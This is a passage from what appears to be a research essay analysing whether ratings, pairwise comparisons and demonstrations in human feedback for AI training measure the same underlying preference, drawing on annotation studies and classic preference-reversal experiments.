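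Agreement is still weak when ties are excluded. Ratings and choices both produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winner was the same in 66% of those, compared with 50% expected by chance (kappa = 0.32). Across all pairs, including ties, the two methods agreed on 40.6%, compared with 33% expected by chance given how often each method produced each verdict. Kappa is therefore (0.406 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.11, which is very low.

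Whether this shows a difference between ratings and comparisons depends on how well people agreed within each method. For comparisons, Bansal and colleagues checked the majority of three workers against a fourth and report 62.7% agreement. That figure can't be compared directly with the 40.6%, because it includes half a point whenever one side records a tie and the other doesn't. Under the same rule, the 40.6% becomes 63.1% (40.6 + 22.5).

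The ratings matched the choices about as well as one chooser matched the others. Both figures are close to the 56% that two unrelated sets of verdicts with the table's totals would score by chance under the half-point rule.

This comparison still counts slightly against the view that ratings and choices measure the same thing. The 63.1% is the agreement between two panels of three people, and the 62.7% is the agreement between a panel and one person. A panel should be less noisy than one person, so two panels that measure the same thing equally well should agree more often than a panel and an individual, but the difference was only 0.4 percentage points. Either a method effect reduced the agreement or the ratings were noisier than the choices.

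The ratings were noisy. A fourth worker's score differed from the rounded average of the other three by 1.08 points on average. The two replies' scores were an average of 1.58 points apart when ratings and choices agreed on the winner, and 1.28 points apart when they disagreed. After rounding, the smallest gap that can produce a winner is 1, so the disagreements were concentrated among pairs that the raters scored almost the same. Random error would produce this pattern, but so would a modest method effect, because it can only change the winner when the scores are already close.

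Differences between people could also account for some of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues describe the ratings and rankings as coming from the same annotators, but according to the original paper's appendix, 26 workers took part and 13 gave each kind of feedback. If the raters cared more about accuracy and the rankers more about style, the table would show disagreement even if each person was perfectly consistent. The researchers tried different sets of three workers and found that the disagreement rate barely changed. But any two sets of three drawn from the same four people share at least two members, so this is weak evidence of how a new group would behave.

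Another result in the appendix makes it harder to attribute the disagreement between ratings and choices to the form of the answer. The researchers collected a further set of ratings in which people saw both replies side by side and scored each one from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the original ratings on 58% of pairs, about as often as ratings and choices did, even though both sets used the same scale. Seeing the replies together may explain the difference, but noise could also produce the whole 58%. Collecting the original ratings a second time from new people would have shown whether it does.

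The AI annotator's results partly test whether noise explains the disagreement between ratings and choices. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on 42,000 pairs at its least random setting, where it should give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Its ratings and choices still disagreed 58% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.06, so its disagreement must be mostly systematic. Some of it reflects a bias toward the first or second reply, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the model's choice changed with the order. People may not share that bias, and a 2023 model is a poor guide to current ones.

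### Ratings and choices from one sitting

For Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, annotators saw a prompt with two replies, scored each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities, and then said which they preferred and by how much. The preference scale had no middle option, so annotators had to choose one reply unless both were too bad to judge. The overall preference correlated at 0.9024 with the difference between the two replies' helpfulness scores.

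This is far closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found. To compare the two results, we can code each verdict in their table as 1 for the first reply, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie, which gives a correlation of about 0.2 between ratings and choices. This coding ignores the size of each difference, which lowers the correlation somewhat, but could hardly explain a gap of 0.7.

In the Nvidia procedure, annotators chose between two replies right after scoring them in the same task, which pushes agreement up. An annotator who has just given one reply a 4 and the other a 2 has an obvious choice, and any misreading affects both the scores and the choice. The order of the replies may also have raised agreement. Annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and the helpfulness scores favored the second reply by almost the same margin. Wang and colleagues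 suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second replies, in which case the difference in quality is real. They also suggest that people may be more impressed by the reply they read last. That error would affect both kinds of feedback and make them agree more.

The other feature is that the researchers removed outlying answers. Three to five annotators handled each task, and the researchers kept the three preferences closest to each other. They then dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart. In their example, a task with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 is excluded because the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) still span 4 points.

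These steps raised kappa, in a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, from 0.489 to 0.843. If we treat 0.489 as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of 0.74, and its correlation with a perfect set of ratings could be at most √0.74 = 0.86. The reported correlation is higher than that, so the filtering, the shared errors or both probably inflated it. The reported correlation describes how well ratings and choices agree on tasks where people agree with each other.

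Wang and colleagues also found that annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs whose replies had the same helpfulness score. They take this as evidence that comparisons pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale.

That is plausible, but the procedure could also produce the 45.5% by chance. Suppose annotators see no difference between two replies but can't call them equal, so they mark one at random as slightly better. Three annotators all pick the same reply 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three pick the same reply 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always do. Keeping the three closest answers turns each of these cases into a unanimous preference. Depending on how many tasks had four or five annotators, random choices alone might account for the whole figure. To rule that out, researchers would need to check the preferences against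 new annotators.

### The same experts on different days

Zhao and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting and assigned five to each of three categories of 50 paintings. Each specialist first scored every painting in the category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. To reduce differences in how the specialists used the scale, the researchers let them consult reference paintings for each score level throughout the rating phase. After a two-day rest, the specialists compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities and could declare ties. The break made them less likely to remember particular scores.

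The specialists agreed more with each other when they compared paintings than when they rated them. The researchers turned each specialist's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when the specialists don't agree. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

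This overstates the advantage of a single comparison. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per specialist but received only one rating, and the comparisons took up 108 of the project's 115 hours. Zhao and colleagues therefore also converted the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs, so that they could match one judgment against another. Comparisons still had a modest advantage, with a kappa of 0.373 against 0.306 for ratings. All five specialists gave the same verdict on 42.4% of pairs when comparing and on 28.7% when the verdict came from their ratings.

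Higher agreement between specialists doesn't show that comparisons are more valid, since a method effect they all share would also raise agreement. To test convergent validity, we need the correlation between the ranking from a group's ratings and the ranking from its comparisons. Zhao and colleagues don't report this correlation. Instead, they combine the two kinds of feedback, using comparisons to order the paintings and the ratings with the least disagreement to fix the scale.

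Their other figures let us estimate that correlation. On average, two specialists' rankings correlated at 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. The combined rankings of five specialists would therefore have reliabilities of about 0.93 and 0.89. If ratings and comparisons measure the same thing, the two combined rankings should correlate at about √(0.93 × 0.89) = 0.91. The correlation could be somewhat higher, since the same five people gave both kinds of feedback and would bring the same personal tastes to each. A correlation of 0.75 would be strong evidence of a method effect. Zhao and colleagues say they will release the individual judgments, which would be enough to calculate the actual correlation.

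For chatbots, the most promising data come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 25 ratings for each of 15 replies per request (18,750 ratings). In separate sessions, they collected 25 choices for each of 10 pairs of replies per request (12,500 choices). They used the ratings and the choices as two separate benchmarks to test whether automated judges match people.

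Averaging this many judgments per item greatly raises the limit that random error places on agreement between ratings and choices. Even if a single rating had a reliability of just 0.17, the average of 25 would reach 0.84, so random error could no longer explain poor agreement. Open-ended requests are also a demanding test, because they have many good answers and people often disagree about which they prefer. Jiang and colleagues found pairs where the annotators spread almost evenly across the five options, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other. The average for such a pair is close to a tie, and two kinds of feedback can match on that average without matching for any individual.

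### Why the results are so far apart

The difficulty of the pairs has a large effect on agreement, even if the people and methods stay the same. For example, an annotator might follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and give ratings that, once converted into verdicts, are exactly as accurate as her choices. If two replies differ by 1 unit of latent reward, she picks the better one 73% of the time with each method, and the two methods agree 61% of the time. If the replies differ by 3 units, those figures rise to 95% and 91%. A researcher could therefore get either agreement rate by selecting different pairs.

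In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people chose between captions that already had ratings, and the majority choice matched the order of the ratings on every pair. Many of the pairs set a very good caption against a very bad one, which the paper gives as one reason the choices were nearly unanimous. Perfect agreement on such easy pairs is weak evidence of convergent validity, because even a strong method effect wouldn't change which caption won.

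Bansal and colleagues were at the other extreme, with replies that differed little in quality. Both replies in each pair came from the same model, and people scored about 80% of all replies above the midpoint. Random error and any method effect could therefore easily change which reply people favored. A developer can't infer from either extreme how ratings and comparisons would agree on the pairs that matter in training. As an assistant improves, its replies become more alike in quality, so the difficult pairs are the more relevant ones.

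Agreement also depends on who gives the feedback and when. Bansal and colleagues used different people for each kind of feedback, so their design underestimates convergent validity by counting differences of taste as disagreement. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds from the same people within minutes, which overestimates it because shared mistakes count as agreement. The true correlation for chatbot replies probably lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, a range too wide to be of much use. It is better to have the same people return after a few days, as Zhao and colleagues did, provided that researchers also repeat each kind of feedback to find the ceiling on agreement.

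The available data neither show nor rule out that ratings and comparisons measure different things. The result for ratings made side by side is a reason to suspect that presentation has some effect. The best-known evidence for a large inconsistency looks much weaker once we account for ties and noise. However, Bansal and colleagues found that the choice between ratings and comparisons affected which trained system looked better, and noise alone wouldn't obviously explain that.

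### Ratings and rankings of values in surveys

Survey researchers faced the same problem decades earlier, when they had to choose between asking people to rate each value and asking them to rank the values. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the two methods using the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults that asked about desirable qualities in children. Ratings and rankings put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but they differed in which qualities tended to go together in the same person's answers. Researchers use that pattern to infer underlying attributes (latent variables), so the two methods implied different attributes.

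Ratings and rankings can agree on average even when they disagree for every annotator. Suppose one annotator rates warmth above brevity but ranks brevity first, and a second annotator does the opposite. Both methods could then show the two qualities as equal on average, although neither annotator answered consistently.

A follow-up paper, *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, examined the hypothesis that correlations among values, and between values and other characteristics, stay the same whether people rate or rank the values. If this is true, researchers can ignore the form of the question when they study who values what, even if the form shifts everyone's answers. Alwin and Krosnick's results are evidence against the hypothesis.

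These surveys asked people about abstract qualities, whereas annotators judge particular replies, and ranking a whole list isn't the same task as choosing between two items. Still, the findings suggest checking whether each person's ratings and comparisons agree. Nearly every AI study above combined several annotators' answers before checking for agreement. A developer who trains one reward for everybody mostly needs the averages to agree. If the reward is meant to fit a particular person, that person's own ratings and comparisons need to agree, and agreement between averages wouldn't show that they do.

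## Why ratings and comparisons come apart, and whether a settled preference lies behind them

The form of a question can change people's answers for several reasons, and each would distort a learned reward differently. Psychologists and economists discovered most of these reasons by asking people about bets, road safety and dictionaries. The most famous of these experiments is less relevant to ratings and comparisons than it seems.

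### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average.

The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but they put a higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

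Random error can't explain these reversals. Suppose a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and that errors make choices and prices each contradict the true preference at some fixed rate. Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for p and found that p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295. Its largest possible value is 0.25, so no p fits the data. The closest is p = 1/2, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common. But students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and chose the long shot and priced the safer bet higher in 3.1%. They weren't indifferent either, since they described their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

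Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually by too little. A choice between bets has no such starting point. Another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more people priced the long shot above the safer bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had almost no relationship to their choices (−0.03). Differences in possible losses strongly affected choices (0.82) but not prices. A researcher who inferred people's values from their prices would conclude that they care about prizes and ignore losses, while one who used their choices would conclude the opposite.

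The economists Grether and Plott (1979) suspected that the effect would disappear if people had money at stake. In their experiment, people who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without incentives and 70% of the time with them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

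However, this reversal is between choices and prices, and a price isn't a rating. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in earlier work that ratings of how attractive a bet is depend mainly on the probabilities, as choices do. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that ratings and prices put the same bets in different orders. So ratings are closer to choices than to prices here. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the reversal as a case of people choosing one option and rating another higher on a numerical scale, but the experiment didn't measure ratings.

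The same mechanism might affect AI feedback, with a feature counting for more when it comes in the same units as the answer. Suppose an annotator scores a piece of code from 1 to 5, and the code passes four of five tests. She may start at 4 and subtract too little for code that nobody could maintain. If she saw it next to a cleaner program that passes three tests, she might choose the cleaner one. The betting experiments don't test this prediction.

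### The most important attribute

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road safety programmes. One would reduce annual casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When people were asked to choose, 67% picked the first, safer programme. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who filled in $30 million as the cost of the safer programme, for example, implicitly rejected it at $55 million. Only 4% of these answers implied a preference for the safer programme.

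People who have to choose between two options tend to pick the one that is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to justify. When they instead fill in a missing number to make the options equally good, they have to work out how much of one attribute they would give up for the other. Psychologists call the extra weight that the most important attribute gets in choices the prominence effect.

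Annotators don't usually fill in missing numbers, but *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the comparison to other kinds of answers. The most important attribute had more influence on choices and judgments of preference strength than on ratings, and it had the least influence on matching and monetary values. We should therefore expect ratings and comparisons of assistant replies to differ in the same direction as in the road safety experiment, but by less. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a reply after comparing two, but this probably wouldn't correct the bias toward the most important attribute, because judgments of preference strength show it too.

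Suppose an annotator judges two replies to a medical question and cares most about accuracy. The first reply deserves 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and the second deserves 7 for both. If she gives the two qualities equal weight when she rates the replies, the second wins by 7 to 6.5. If she gives accuracy 70% of the weight when she chooses between them, the first wins by 7.5 to 7. A reward learned from her choices would put more weight on accuracy than one learned from her ratings, even if she made no random errors.

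### Judging alone and side by side

Some attributes are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered an average of $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

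Both groups answered with prices, so the reversal came entirely from whether they saw the dictionaries together. Completeness might be the equivalent of the entry count in an assistant's reply. An annotator who reads one answer about a drug's side effects may not notice that it omits an interaction with alcohol, but the omission becomes obvious if a second answer mentions it. A typo is easy to spot either way. Ratings of single replies would therefore put more weight on typos and less on omissions than comparisons do.

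Ratings don't always involve single replies, though. In Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and used a slider to score up to four replies to their opening message. Nvidia's annotators also saw two replies before scoring either. Evaluability gives no reason for these ratings to differ from comparisons, while prominence still does. To separate the two effects, researchers would need all four combinations of rating or choosing and seeing replies alone or together. (Choosing alone would mean accepting or rejecting a single reply.)

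Side-by-side judgment isn't automatically the better measure. It helps people spot important omissions, but it also draws attention to small differences in length or tone that a user who sees only one reply wouldn't notice. If the latent reward is meant to represent how good a reply is for that user, comparisons can give these differences too much weight.

### Ratings as teaching signals

People who give feedback to a system while it learns may be trying to teach it rather than describe how good its behaviour is. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcement* (Ho et al., 2019), people training virtual learners praised steps in the right direction but didn't always punish a learner enough for undoing them. Suppose a step forward earns 1 point and a step back loses half a point. A learner that maximises points can gain half a point on every round trip, so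 it can keep going back and forth instead of finishing. A learner that interprets praise as a sign that it is on the right track wouldn't have this problem.

MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's reaction to a behaviour also depends on what the learner was doing before. The same performance got a better reception when it was an improvement than when it was a decline. Jeon and colleagues' model treats approval in a similar way. If b is the standard of the learner's current behaviour, then

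$$\text{feedback} = r(\text{reply}) - b.$$

Suppose an early version of an assistant usually writes replies worth 2 units of latent reward, and a reply worth 3 gets a score of +1. After training, the assistant usually writes replies worth 4, and the same reply gets −1. If developers pool the scores from before and after training, the reply averages 0, although its latent reward never changed. A better reply, worth 3.5 but scored only after training, would get −0.5 and rank below it.

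Comparisons don't have this problem, because b is the same for both replies. So ratings and comparisons collected in a single session may agree closely even if ratings from different months don't. How much this affects chatbot data is unclear. Annotators usually judge replies from a queue and don't watch a model learn, but they could still form a standard from recent replies.

### The argument that asking creates the preference

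All of these mechanisms are compatible with a person who has one settled preference and reports it imperfectly. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues for something stronger, that people often have no preference to report until someone asks. Applied to human feedback, the argument goes like this:

1. If a person has a settled preference between two options, every reasonable way of asking for it should produce the same answer, apart from random error.
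2. Choices, prices and matching produce systematically different answers.
3. The differences persist when people have money at stake and receive careful instructions, so carelessness doesn't explain them.
4. No way of asking is neutral, so nobody can say which answer is the preference and which is the distortion.
5. People therefore build their preferences while they answer, using whatever the question brings to mind, and there is no single latent reward for feedback to measure.

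The experiments support the second and third premises well, at least for bets. Tversky thought the way choices depend on how people are asked was perhaps the main evidence that "calls for a constructive approach" to preference. But the first premise is too strong. Two thermometers can give systematically different readings of the same temperature, and two kinds of feedback can give different measurements of the same latent reward if either contains a method effect.

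The conclusion therefore depends on the fourth premise, that we can't tell the preference from the distortion, but sometimes we can. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who said of the price he had set, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29", meaning his odds of winning. His choice did take the odds into account, so it's reasonable to trust it more than his price. Prominence is harder to judge, because people who choose based on casualties may be avoiding a difficult trade-off, or they may sincerely believe that money shouldn't count for much against lives.

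Answers can also be stable within each method and still conflict between methods. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of another interview, a student chose the safer bet on all three occasions. Yet he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, so his prices always ranked the long shot higher. Repeating either question wouldn't show whether he had one preference and a large method effect, or two ways of valuing bets with nothing more basic behind them.

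The argument is strongest for options that are close in value or that trade one good quality against another. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the average value of their bets. We should not expect the same reversals between a correct answer and a wrong one, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

### Experience, random variation and robust choices

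Plott, the economist who had repeated the betting experiment with Grether, offered one reply to Slovic. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) is that people do have underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. If so, people should answer inconsistently when a task is unfamiliar and become more consistent as they learn. In some laboratory markets, reversals did become less common over repeated rounds.

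The casino results are some evidence against this, although gamblers have much more practice at choosing bets than at pricing them. Interviews with 11 students who had played for real money also give mixed support. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more changed only after the interviewer explained how someone could exploit them. The student in the transcript would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet he liked better, and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each time. The other two students understood how they could be exploited and still refused to change anything.

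Even if Plott is right, annotators rarely get the kind of experience his hypothesis requires. They may judge thousands of replies, but they don't send the messages or follow the medical advice in them, so they don't find out whether they chose well. Their answers could become more consistent with practice simply because they form habits.

A different defence uses random-utility models, such as Bradley-Terry. These assume that the value a person places on an option varies from one occasion to the next around a stable average. The latent reward is that average. On this view, someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often a good description of preferences that people construct on the spot, but object that such a model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from answers that depend systematically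 on wording or presentation order.

The betting data illustrate the second problem. Random variation around one average can't produce reversals that go almost entirely in one direction. A model with separate averages for choices and prices would fit the data, but it would no longer contain a single latent reward. A model with one average and a method effect for prices would also fit. The disagreement about constructed preferences is partly about which of these models is true.

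Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid that question by using only choices that stay the same across frames, meaning features of the situation that shouldn't matter. In their framework, one option is better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, under any frame. Pairs without a consistent winner remain unranked. A developer could do something similar by training only on pairs where an annotator's rating and choice agree.

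If we apply this rule to Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, treating choosing and pricing as two frames, 54.4% of answers remain. Of these, 84% favour the long shot, although students chose it only about half the time. When one method has a strong bias, discarding inconsistent answers skews the ones that remain. Here, nearly everyone priced the long shot higher, so a choice could rarely agree with the price unless it also favoured the long shot. Each remaining answer may be correct for the person who gave it, but a reward fitted to all of them would greatly exaggerate how much students like long shots.

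### Inconsistent annotators in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how often annotators have no preference to report. They divide annotations into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task requires it. They recommend excluding these answers or giving them less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator builds on the spot, so it changes with whichever consideration is most noticeable. It carries some information about her values.
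- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the process, such as confusing instructions or careless reading.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's actual values or tastes, even if she hasn't fully made up her mind.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched this dataset and PRISM for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms.

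Both counts include differences that make sense. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained the same reply twice. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different replies, as the task asked. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the requests differ in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one request describes children tormenting a cat, and the other asks for graphic detail of its injuries. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, people gave the higher score to the request that Ghafouri and colleagues considered more harmful.

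The paper's claim that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs calls for even more caution. That figure is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%, and probably comes from a much larger pool in the paper's appendix, where 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, each of which opens with an average of nearly four replies to the same message, giving about 42,000 pairs of replies to the same message. If these make up most of the pool, the 56.4% mainly reflects that people thought some models' replies were better than others.

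The repeated items are stronger evidence. In 44 of the 65 pairs, the message, reply and model were identical, but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't settled.

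These proportions don't measure how common each type is in PRISM. The researchers selected the cases because the scores differed, which excludes anyone with a stable preference, as they acknowledge. They don't report how many identical pairs received similar scores, so we can't calculate how often people contradict themselves. The classification also relied heavily on content. The researchers counted all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about them. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, where the researchers argue the problem matters most.

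Annotators may have had reason to score some identical replies differently. "You're welcome!" can end a useful conversation or a frustrating one, and a person may score it accordingly. From the second message onward, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model at once, so some identical replies may have appeared together. The sliders also hid the number, so people could not deliberately repeat an earlier score, which could explain a gap of a few points but not one of 90.

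For PluriHarms, the best test uses three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. Across these pairs, 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In the pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people had a gap that large, but the average scores were almost the same (48 and 49), so the wording didn't shift scores in a consistent direction. In the pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, the averages were 80 and 65, so either the wording had a systematic effect or people saw a difference that the researchers didn't. Nobody scored an identical request twice, so we don't know how much the scores would have varied without any change in wording.

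The details of Ghafouri and colleagues' study support smaller effects than they claim for removing inconsistent annotators, which they say changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts the average score by 13 points. They repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them scored a request above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average scores, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline requests, whose verdicts are easy to change.

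It isn't clear that the removed annotators were inconsistent, either. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each person's scores within a theme by the variance of that person's scores for randomly selected requests. But Li and colleagues wrote the requests within a theme to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones can get a high inconsistency ratio.

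The limits of the scale could also explain part of the reported link between consistency and severity (a correlation of −0.65 between the inconsistency ratio and a person's average harm score). Suppose a lenient annotator scores four requests in a serious theme at 60, 70, 80 and 90, and four in a mild theme at 0, 10, 20 and 30. Her inconsistency ratio is 0.14 for both themes. A stricter annotator adds 30 points to every score but can't go above 100, so her scores for the serious theme are 90, 100, 100 and 100. Her ratio is only 0.03 for that theme and 0.19 for the mild one. Her average is therefore 0.11, which makes her appear more consistent than the lenient annotator, even though both follow their own standards perfectly. The gap in this example is small, and its real size depends on how many themes are serious, but because of this effect, the correlation alone doesn't show that people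 without real preferences are more permissive.

There is still evidence that some people give very different scores to the same short reply, sometimes within a single study session. The study doesn't show how common this is, and it compares ratings only with other ratings, so it can't show whether a person's ratings and comparisons reflect the same preference.

### Telling a badly reported preference from none

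The same ratings and choices can result from either a settled preference combined with a method effect or a preference formed during questioning. These two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens next.

| Test | One preference, badly reported | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question weeks later, with the wording changed | Mostly the same answer | The answer changes with the wording or the occasion |
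| Estimate the method effect on some pairs, then use a person's ratings to predict her choices on new pairs | The corrected ratings predict her choices about as well as her earlier choices do | The correction captures a general tendency but leaves her own choices hard to predict |
| Ask half the people to rate first and half to choose first, then show them any conflict | Both groups settle on the same answers | People tend to keep whichever answer they gave first |
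| Let people use one of the replies | Their feedback predicts which one they use | Their feedback predicts little once the situation changes |

None of these tests is decisive alone. The student who repeatedly priced one bet higher but chose the other would pass a repetition test on either question. Stable answers to both questions would rule out non-attitudes, but they could still come from two separate ways of judging. The prediction test is more useful here because, if a single preference lies behind both kinds of answer and the method of asking shifts them in a stable way, researchers should be able to predict one kind from the other.

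Changing the order of the questions would most directly test whether asking them creates the preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews came close to such a test, but every student chose before setting prices, and the interviewer pressed harder on those who resisted. A better version would show annotators their conflicting answers without suggesting that either is wrong, and let them keep both.

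Existing data offer only hints about whether people's answers form a coherent whole. In PluriHarms, traits such as education and experience of online abuse predicted how harmful people found the requests, so the answers weren't purely random, but all the traits together explained only about 2% of the variation. PRISM participants said in advance how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them, but these statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular replies. Kirk and colleagues point out that the topics, the models or the task design could explain the weak correlation.

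Researchers would also need to analyse different kinds of content separately, because consistency averaged over greetings, medical advice and controversial celebrities could be moderate even if it isn't moderate for any one of them.

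## Demonstrations and corrections as measurements

People who rate or compare outputs judge something that already exists, while people who give demonstrations or corrections have to produce something themselves, so the result also depends on their skill, knowledge and effort. The annotator who wrote three sentences about the loan may have wanted a warmer message but not known how to write one.

A lower rationality parameter allows for more random error, so it can't account for the consistent errors that lack of skill causes. If someone can only write stiffly, a reward fitted to fifty of her messages will favour stiff prose, and each further message will make the learner more confident in that reward.

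### People who prefer the model's version

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. As references, they used short summaries written by the posts' own writers. Annotators preferred the models' summaries to these references. If we treat the references as demonstrations, they disagree with the annotators' comparisons, because under the choice model a demonstration is evidence of the best summary its writer could have written.

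This is weak evidence that demonstrations and comparisons measure different values. The writers and the judges were different people, and a forum user who quickly summarizes her own post isn't trying to meet an annotator's standards.

The choice formula also predicts such a gap for one person with one set of values. Suppose β is 1 and an annotator could write either one excellent summary with a reward of 3 or any of 100 passable ones, each with a reward of 0. She writes the excellent one only 17% of the time, because there are so many passable ones. But if she sees it next to a passable one, she picks it 95% of the time. So she would usually prefer a model's excellent summary to her own.

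A method effect would show up as a consistent difference between what people write and what they prefer, and length is an obvious candidate.

### Demonstrating in order to teach

The wish to teach affects demonstrations as well as ratings. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches a person walk to a destination. The robot knows that the pavement is allowed but not whether the grass is. If the grass is allowed, a person who just wants to get there is equally likely to take either route, but a person who wants to teach the robot walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

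What the robot should infer from her route depends on what it assumes about her purpose. Suppose it starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees her take the pavement. It should raise that probability to 67% if it assumes she is just walking, but it should be certain if it assumes she is teaching, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could.

Milli and Dragan tested this with data that Ho and colleagues collected for *Showing versus doing* (2016). Sixty workers on Mechanical Turk moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. The grid's tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a second person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and they also earned a bonus for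 that person's points.

The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once. The researchers had set the value of every tile, so this difference came from the wish to teach, not from the tiles' values. A learner with only eight possible rewards to choose from could take the loops only as a sign that a colour was safe. A learner that can give tiles any value could also infer that the tiles earn points, and would then loop over them itself.

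A learner could try to allow for teaching, but it would have to know when people are doing it. Milli and Dragan prove which mistake is worse. They call a learner literal if it assumes that people simply pursue the reward, and pedagogic if it assumes that people are trying to teach. The proof compares them in three steps:

1. With a teacher, the pedagogic learner does at least as well as the literal one, because it has the right model of her.
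2. The literal learner does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who simply pursues the reward, because the teacher picks demonstrations that help it.
3. With someone who simply pursues the reward, the literal learner does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because now the literal learner has the right model.

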